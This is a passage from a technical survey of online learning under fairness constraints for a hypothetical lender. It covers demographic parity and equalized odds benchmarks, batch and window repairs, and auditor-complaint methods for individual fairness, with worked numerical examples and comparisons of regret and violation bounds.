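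The natural benchmark class contains every policy that meets this tolerance over the whole sequence. A learner cannot compete with this class if an adversary controls the order of arrivals. Suppose 4,000 members of group A apply first, all of whom look alike and repay with probability one half. Then 4,000 members of group B apply, and either all of them repay or none do. The best fair policy is to accept everyone in the first case and reject everyone in the second, with about 2,000 mistakes in each.

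The lender has to choose group A's acceptance rate before it knows which case applies, and group B's rate must then be within 10 percentage points of group A's. The safest choice is to accept half of group A. The lender must then accept between 40% and 60% of group B, so it makes at least 1,600 extra mistakes in either case, even though it knows the group shares, the deadline and every past label.

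Requiring the benchmark to meet the tolerance in every round makes low regret possible, but it removes almost every useful policy. With equal groups, gₜ(π) is either π(xₜ) or −π(xₜ), so the tolerance limits every applicant's acceptance probability π(xₜ) to at most 0.05. This excludes even the policy of accepting everyone, which is perfectly fair, because its gₜ is +1 or −1 in every round.

The benchmark is even stranger when groups differ in size, because it restricts acceptances more tightly in the smaller group. At the hypothetical bank, a quarter of applicants are young, so accepting a young applicant changes the young group's constraint by 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. The benchmark then allows acceptance probabilities of up to 5% for experienced applicants but only 1.7% for young ones. Even a policy that accepted only people who repay, at these maximum probabilities, would have an error of 26%. Rejecting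 everyone has an error of 27.5%, while the earlier rule C, which satisfies parity exactly, has an error of 19%. The lender could therefore reject everyone and still have little regret against this benchmark.

The strict measure of violation has an even worse effect. A lender that accepts everyone exceeds the tolerance by 0.95 in every round, even though the gap between the groups averages zero. To keep its total strict violation to order √T, a lender with equal groups would have to lower its average acceptance rate to about 5% or less.

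The other guarantees offer little help:

- With a two-sided tolerance of 0.05, no policy can have a margin above 0.05, so Castiglioni and colleagues' method guarantees less than 5% of the best reward. If the reward is the share of correct decisions, a lender does far better by tossing a coin for each applicant.
- The omniprediction benchmark requires a margin of T^(−1/4), which is above 0.05 until T reaches 160,000. Before then, the benchmark is empty. A lender that followed the method with correct forecasts of the group would also accept nobody with a probability above 0.05.

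### Batches, windows and estimated shares

One repair is to put a batch of applicants from both groups in each round and compare acceptance rates within the batch. Accepting everyone then satisfies parity exactly, as does any rule that gives everyone the same probability of acceptance. But a selective rule that is fair in the population can still fail in a batch by chance. For example, suppose the rule accepts everyone with a feature that 30% of each group have. Even if each batch has equal numbers from both groups, the applicants from one group may happen to have the feature more often than those from the other.

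| People in each batch | Chance of breaking the 0.05 tolerance in one batch | Chance of passing 1,000 batches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | Practically none |
| 400 | 2.5% | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 61% |
| 1,400 | 0.004% | 96% |

Large batches keep fair rules in the benchmark, but the lender can update its policy only once per batch. With 1,000 batches of 1,400 people, regret of order √T is about 32 batches, or 44,000 applicants. If the same 1.4 million people arrived one at a time, regret would be about 1,200 applicants. An adversary can also fill a single batch with strong applicants from one group and weak ones from the other. Every rule that separates strong from weak applicants then violates the fairness constraint, so only rules that treat nearly everyone alike remain in the benchmark.

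If applicants are independent draws, the benchmark of Yu and colleagues fits better because it includes every policy that meets the tolerance in the population, and it doesn't need batches. However, their theorem does not cover this case directly, because it requires the adversary to choose the losses independently of the sampled constraints, and in lending the same applicant determines both the loss and the constraint.

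Another repair is to require the benchmark to satisfy the constraint over every window of K consecutive rounds. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this "K-benchmark" for long-term budgets. Setting K = 1 gives the every-round benchmark, and K = T gives the benchmark that Mannor and colleagues proved unattainable. For parity, K must be large enough that the groups appear in roughly their usual proportions in every window.

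A policy that accepts everyone needs long windows. With equal groups, its average constraint value over a window of K rounds has a standard deviation of 1/√K, so the tolerance of 0.05 is four standard deviations wide only when K reaches 6,400. A fair rule that accepts 30% of applicants needs only 1,920 rounds, because chance variation in who applies affects gₜ less when the lender accepts fewer people. Comparing rates within each window would avoid this effect, as it does for batches. But windows cannot fix the problem in the example with 4,000 members of each group in turn, since a shorter window may contain only one group.

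The lender also has to know the group shares. If it uses an estimate p̂ₐ in place of pₐ, a policy that accepts a share r of each group appears to have a gap of r(pₐ/p̂ₐ − 1). Suppose a lender estimated that 25% of applicants are young, but the share has since risen to 35%. If it accepts 40% of each group, it appears to favour the young by 16 percentage points. An algorithm that corrected this apparent gap would reject more young applicants without good reason.

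For independent applicants, the lender can estimate the shares from early data and widen the tolerance to allow for error, as in the batch setting. Small groups again need much more data. To keep the apparent gap of a policy that accepts everyone below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the lender needs about 1,500 applicants if the group's share is one half, and about 75,000 if it is 2%. No early sample is enough against an adversary, because the adversary can change the shares later.

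### Why equalized odds is harder

For equal true positive rates, the constraint becomes

gₜ(π) = π(xₜ) × 1{Yₜ = 1} × (1{Aₜ = a}/p₍ₐ,₁₎ − 1/p₁)

where p₍ₐ,₁₎ is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and repay, and p₁ is the share who repay. Under parity, a lender that sees the group and knows the shares can compute gₜ before it decides. If it has accepted too few young people, it can deliberately accept the next one. Under equalized odds, it cannot tell whether the next young applicant will repay, so it does not know whether accepting that person would narrow the gap in true positive rates. Long-term constraint algorithms can cope with learning gₜ after the decision, but, like the earlier model of lending with partial feedback, they usually assume that it arrives before the next one.

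The shares in the formula are also harder to obtain. The lender can count how many young people apply, but if it rejects some of them, it cannot count how many would have repaid. An adversary that controls the labels can change these shares at any time.

If the benchmark must satisfy this constraint in every round, it may absurdly accept everyone who defaults but almost no one who repays, because the constraint on true positive rates ignores people who default. Adding the matching constraint on false positive rates would exclude nearly everyone who defaults as well.

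Each batch needs enough repayers from each group, not just enough applicants. At the hypothetical bank, where young repayers are 2.5% of applicants, a batch of 1,400 applicants would contain about 35 young repayers. If their true positive rate is 70%, chance alone would move the rate in a batch up or down by as much as about 15 percentage points. Larger batches would reduce this error only if repayers kept arriving from both groups, which the adversary in Blum and colleagues' impossibility result prevents. The predictors in that result are fair over every complete sequence, but those that accept some repayers break the constraint in individual rounds. The positive results for every-round benchmarks therefore do not contradict the impossibility result.

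## Constraints known only through an auditor's complaints

The algorithms for changing constraints all learn the constraint function after each round. A lender may not get this information, because people often recognise unfair treatment without being able to state the rule it breaks. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) studies a lender that decides on a small batch of applicants in each round. An auditor may then point out two applicants whom the lender treated too differently. The paper first appeared in 2020, and the 2022 version corrects its main fairness theorem.

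### Fairness between two people

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Let π(x) be the probability of accepting an applicant with features x, and let d(x, x′) measure how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for a loan. A policy is α-fair on a pair if

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + α

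If the distance is 0.1 and α is 0.1, the two acceptance probabilities may differ by at most 0.2. Randomized classifiers are almost unavoidable because a deterministic rule with a cut-off accepts someone just above it and rejects someone just below it, so the acceptance probabilities of two nearly identical people differ by 1.

*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that task-specific distances such as d are rarely available in practice. An earlier method by Gillen and others used an auditor, but it assumed that d follows a particular formula and that the auditor reports every violation. Bechavod, Jung and Wu assume only that d is symmetric and never negative. In their method, d may change from round to round, and the auditor needs to report only one violating pair.

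A group's acceptance rate is an average over a population, so one round reveals little about it. A pairwise constraint involves only two people and their acceptance probabilities, so an auditor can judge it immediately. Accepting everyone, which broke the round-by-round version of parity, satisfies every pairwise constraint in every round. The benchmark set of policies that are fair in every round is therefore never empty, and it may contain useful policies. Even an adversary that chooses who applies and who repays cannot make earlier decisions unfair.

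The constraint applies only to applicants in the same round, so a lender may treat two similar applicants quite differently if one applies on Monday and the other on Tuesday. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) cites a result by Gupta and Kamble that regret must grow in proportion to T if constraints also apply across rounds. Individual fairness also does not guarantee group fairness. If the auditor considers young and experienced applicants dissimilar, the lender may accept the two groups at very different rates.

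### Turning a complaint into training data

In each round, k people apply. The auditor complains if the gap in acceptance probabilities for some pair exceeds d + α + ε. The benchmark contains the policies that are α-fair on every pair in every round, so ε is the margin between what the auditor tolerates and what the benchmark allows. The method of Bechavod, Jung and Wu has four steps:

1. The lender decides on the batch and learns all k labels.
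2. If the auditor names a pair, the lender adds C copies of the favoured applicant with the label 0 and C copies of the other applicant with the label 1.
3. If there is no complaint, the lender adds C copies of an arbitrary person with each label. These cost every policy the same and only keep the batch size constant.
4. The lender passes the enlarged batch to any ordinary online learner.

The expected loss on the copies in step 2 is C × π(x) + C × (1 − π(x′)), where x is the favoured applicant. This equals C plus C times the gap, so the copies penalise the gap without the lender needing to know the distance or the size of the violation. In the terms of the 2018 reduction, they raise the cost of accepting x by C and lower the cost of accepting x′ by C.

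For example, suppose k = 2, α = ε = 0.1 and C = 30. The lender accepts one applicant with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, and the auditor puts their distance at 0.1. The gap of 0.4 exceeds the permitted 0.3, so the auditor complains and the batch grows from 2 to 62. The copies add 30 + 30 × 0.4 = 42 to the lender's loss. A benchmark policy has a gap of at most 0.2, so the copies would add at most 30 + 30 × 0.2 = 36 to its loss.

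In general, a complaint adds at least Cε more to the lender's loss than to any benchmark policy's. The lender can offset at most k of this by classifying the real applicants better. Setting C to (k + 1)/ε, which is 30 here, ensures that the lender's loss exceeds the benchmark's by at least 1 in every round with a complaint.

If the learner is Hedge, the paper bounds both the extra mistakes and the number of rounds with a violation by (C + k)√(T ln|H|). With 1,000 classifiers and a million rounds, the bound is about 84,000, or 8% of the rounds. With batches of 10 and ε = 0.05, C rises to 220 and the bound to about 600,000. These figures are slightly too low, because the paper takes C + k as the range of the combined loss. The range is actually 2C + k, since a classifier may favour either member of the pair, and the usual Hedge bound then gives about 115,000 instead of 84,000.

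### The correction of January 2022

The original proof did not account for the lender's ability to make up its losses in other rounds. The benchmark is a single policy that must be fair in every round, while the lender may change its policy each round. The lender can therefore do better than every benchmark policy in the rounds without complaints and use that gain to offset the losses from violations.

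The corrected theorem includes this gain. For each benchmark policy, take the lender's mistakes in the rounds without complaints and subtract that policy's mistakes in the same rounds. R is the largest of these differences. The number of rounds with a violation is then at most the learner's regret on the enlarged batches minus R. (A sentence in the paper describes R as covering the rounds with complaints, but the formula and the proof use the others.)

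Bechavod, Jung and Wu then assume that R ≥ 0, meaning that some fair policy is at least as accurate as the lender in the rounds without complaints. The bound of 84,000 violations depends on this assumption, but the bound on extra mistakes does not.

They describe two cases in which R should not be very negative. In the first, the auditor's judgements agree well with who repays. If some fair policy makes only M mistakes in the rounds without complaints, R is at least −M, because the lender cannot make fewer than zero mistakes. A negative R therefore adds at most M to the bound.

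In the other case, the batches resemble each other, for instance because they are large samples from one population. A policy that is fair on one batch is then likely to be fair on the rest, so the lender's policies should be close to those in the benchmark. But their gaps may still be larger by ε, and a small example shows that this difference is enough to make the bound fail.

Suppose the same two applicants arrive in every round. The first repays and the second defaults, but the auditor sees no relevant difference between them, so d = 0. The lender has three classifiers: accept both, reject both, or accept only the first. If it uses the third with probability p, the gap is p and the expected number of mistakes is 1 − p. The benchmark allows p up to 0.1, and the auditor complains when p exceeds 0.2.

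Hedge keeps raising p as long as the auditor doesn't complain, because the third classifier makes one fewer mistake per round than the others. Once p passes 0.2, the auditor complains, which sets the third classifier back by 30 − 1 = 29, and it needs 29 rounds without a complaint to recover. The auditor therefore complains roughly once every 30 rounds for as long as the algorithm runs.

| In each cycle of 30 rounds | Lender's loss minus that of the best fair policy |
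|---|---|
| 29 rounds without a complaint | −0.1 each, −2.9 in total |
| 1 round with a complaint | 3 for the larger gap, −0.1 for fewer mistakes, 2.9 in total |

The lender has no regret on the enlarged batches, yet it causes about 3.3 million complaints over 100 million rounds. With three classifiers, the paper's bound would limit them to about 335,000. The assumption fails here even though every batch is identical. Each gap exceeds the auditor's limit only slightly, but the theorem bounds the number of violations regardless of their size. A larger fixed C would reduce complaints to about one every C rounds, but their number would still grow in proportion to T.

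When the assumption holds and applicants are independent draws, the paper also gives a guarantee for the average of all the lender's policies. The average policy's gap on a pair is at most the average of the individual policies' gaps, so if it exceeds the auditor's limit by more than q/T, at least q of the T policies broke the limit on that pair. With 84,000 violations in a million rounds, the average policy exceeds the limit by more than 0.29 on at most 29% of pairs. Reducing the excess to 0.05 and the share of pairs to 5% would take about 1.2 billion rounds.

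### Panels of auditors and missing labels

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, avoid the assumption by letting C grow with T. Each violation costs the lender at least Cε in extra penalties, and in T rounds it can make at most kT fewer mistakes than the benchmark. The number of violations is therefore at most

(regret on the combined loss + kT) / (Cε)

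With a fixed C, the second term grows in proportion to T. If C grows too fast, the enlarged batches make the regret too large. Bechavod and Roth set C to T^(1/5), which gives bounds of order T^(4/5) on both regret and violations. For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the second term alone exceeds T, the number of rounds, until T reaches 3.2 million.

They also allow for a lender that sees labels only for the people it accepts, and they adjust the losses as the earlier method for partial feedback under group constraints does. Missing labels do not affect the fairness penalty, because the lender chose the labels of the copies itself. The applicants may arrive in any order, and the lender does not have to start by accepting everyone.

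A panel replaces the single auditor, and a complaint counts if at least a share γ of the members object. The proof for one auditor still works because, for any given pair, one member's opinion decides the outcome. Suppose five members put the distance between two applicants at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 60%. Three members must object, and the third objects once the gap exceeds 0.2 + α = 0.3. The panel therefore acts like its third-strictest member on this pair, whatever policy the lender uses. A different member may be decisive for another pair.

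Bechavod extends this to any voting rule under which additional objections never cancel a complaint. For example, a complaint might count if a designated member objects or if four of the five do. A rule that required exactly one objection would not qualify, because widening the gap could prompt a second objection and cancel the complaint.

Auditors must see acceptance probabilities, since a fair policy can look unfair from a single decision. If a lender tosses a coin to decide which of two similar applicants to accept, each has a probability of ½ and the policy is fair, but an auditor who sees only the decision sees one applicant accepted and a similar one rejected.

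This is a problem for Follow the Perturbed Leader, the usual oracle-efficient algorithm, because it draws classifiers without computing their probabilities. Bechavod and Roth draw many classifiers in each round and show the panel the resulting acceptance rates. Over T rounds, their oracle-efficient version has regret and violations each of order T^(41/45), which is about 290,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

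### A multiplier that rises with complaints

Bechavod's 2024 paper replaces the copies with a multiplier λ on the fairness penalty, so the batch keeps its original size. The March 2024 preprint and the version published that summer set λ differently.

In the preprint, the multiplier λ starts at zero. After each round, the algorithm adds μ × (violation − μλ) to it, where μ is 1/√T. A complaint does not reveal the size of the violation, so the algorithm uses about ε/2 when someone complains and zero when nobody does. Each complaint therefore raises λ, and the −μλ term shrinks it very slightly in every round.

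This limits violations even if the lender is much more accurate than the benchmark. Let V be the sum of the stand-in violations. The update rule ensures that the total penalty falls short of what any fixed multiplier λ would have given by at most about √T × λ². Taking λ = V/(2√T) shows that the total penalty is at least about V²/(4√T). The errors in the combined loss are divided by k, so the lender can gain at most 1 per round on the benchmark, or T in total. V²/(4√T) is therefore at most about T, and V is at most about 2T^(3/4). Comparing with λ = 0 instead gives a regret bound of order √T.

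The published version, which Bechavod presented at a 2024 conference, fixes λ at T^(1/4) from the start. The lender can still gain at most T, so dividing by λ again gives violations of order T^(3/4). The stronger penalty raises the regret bound to T^(3/4) as well.

In the example with two recurring applicants, favouring the first saves half a mistake per round after division by k, so the penalty outweighs the gain only when λ exceeds 0.5. In a million rounds with ε = 0.1, each complaint raises the preprint's multiplier by about 0.00005, so it takes about 10,000 complaints to reach 0.5. The published version's multiplier is about 32 throughout.

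The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Labels seen | Penalty weight | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod, Jung and Wu | All | (k + 1)/ε | √T | √T if R ≥ 0 |
| Bechavod and Roth | Accepted only | T^(1/5) | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) |
| Bechavod and Roth, oracle-efficient | Accepted only | T^(4/45) | T^(41/45) | T^(41/45) |
| Bechavod, preprint | All | Rises from 0 | √T | T^(3/4) |
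| Bechavod, preprint | Accepted only | Rises from 0 | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) |
| Bechavod, published | All | T^(1/4) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Bechavod, published | Accepted only | Fixed | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) |

The constants matter. With ε = 0.1, the preprint's argument limits violations to about 80 × T^(3/4), which is less than the number of rounds, T, only after about 41 million rounds. The 2024 algorithms are oracle-efficient and need far fewer oracle calls than earlier ones for large T, but with k = 2, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, they still make about 116,000 calls per round.

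A complaint also gives the lender enough information for a better rate, at least when the list of classifiers is short. On the pair that the auditor names, every benchmark policy must have a gap at least ε smaller than the lender's. The lender knows its own gap, so it can express this as an ordinary constraint that every benchmark policy satisfies and its own policy violated by ε. The algorithm of Sarkar and Sinha accepts any sequence of such constraints. If the lender sees all labels and can store a weight for each classifier, the algorithm limits both regret and complaints to order √T, up to logarithms and a factor of 1/ε, without assuming R ≥ 0. This conclusion does not appear in any of these papers. Bechavod's stand-in violation has nearly the same form, but Bechavod's aim is an algorithm for families too large to list.

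### Auditor and constraint player

In the 2018 method, the constraint player has one multiplier for each constraint and computes every violation from the data. Here the auditor chooses which pair to penalise, and a single number sets the size of the penalty. A separate multiplier for each pair would be useless, because the same two people may never apply together again.

The multipliers in the 2018 paper also fall when a constraint is satisfied with slack. An auditor who reports no violation does not reveal how much slack there is, so the preprint's multiplier can fall only at its fixed rate of shrinkage.

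Choosing the size of the penalty involves the same trade-off on a fixed sample and in the repeated setting. The bound kT/(Cε) comes from the same reasoning as the 2018 limit of about 1/B on the excess violation, summed over rounds. But a higher cap on a fixed sample only adds computing time, whereas a heavier penalty in the repeated setting raises the bound on regret, and the additional mistakes affect real applicants.

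### What the guarantee asks of auditors

Auditing may be more work than people can do. A batch of 20 applicants contains 190 pairs, and the auditor must find a violation whenever there is one. A single auditor, or a panel member with a veto, can stop after finding one pair. Panel members without a veto must list every pair they object to, because if each named only one, they might name different pairs and miss a pair that enough of them object to.

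Each complaint also applies only to the policy in use. If an auditor objects to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the lender does not learn whether 0.7 and 0.4 would have been acceptable. The lender may not know afterwards which policies were in the benchmark.

Only violations that auditors recognise count in the theorems. An auditor who shares the lender's prejudice against young applicants will consider them different from other applicants and will not complain. A panel makes the outcome depend less on any one auditor, but its members can share a prejudice.

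A very strict auditor causes a different problem by regarding nearly everyone as alike. The benchmark then contains only policies that treat applicants almost identically, and a learner can have low regret against them while making many mistakes. An erratic auditor has the same effect, because the distance may change every round. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) studies errors in feedback about numerical constraint values. It proves that with random noise of size σ, guaranteeing regret of order √T can require total violations of order σ√(T log T), even if the constraint never changes. No comparable result covers mistaken complaints about pairs.

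The lender may also respond to a complaint in a way that helps nobody, because the penalty drops by the same amount whether the lender raises one applicant's chances or lowers the other's. A lender that rejects everyone will never receive a complaint. None of the three papers tests its algorithm with human auditors or on data. Bechavod leaves open how many violations are unavoidable for a lender whose regret grows more slowly than T.
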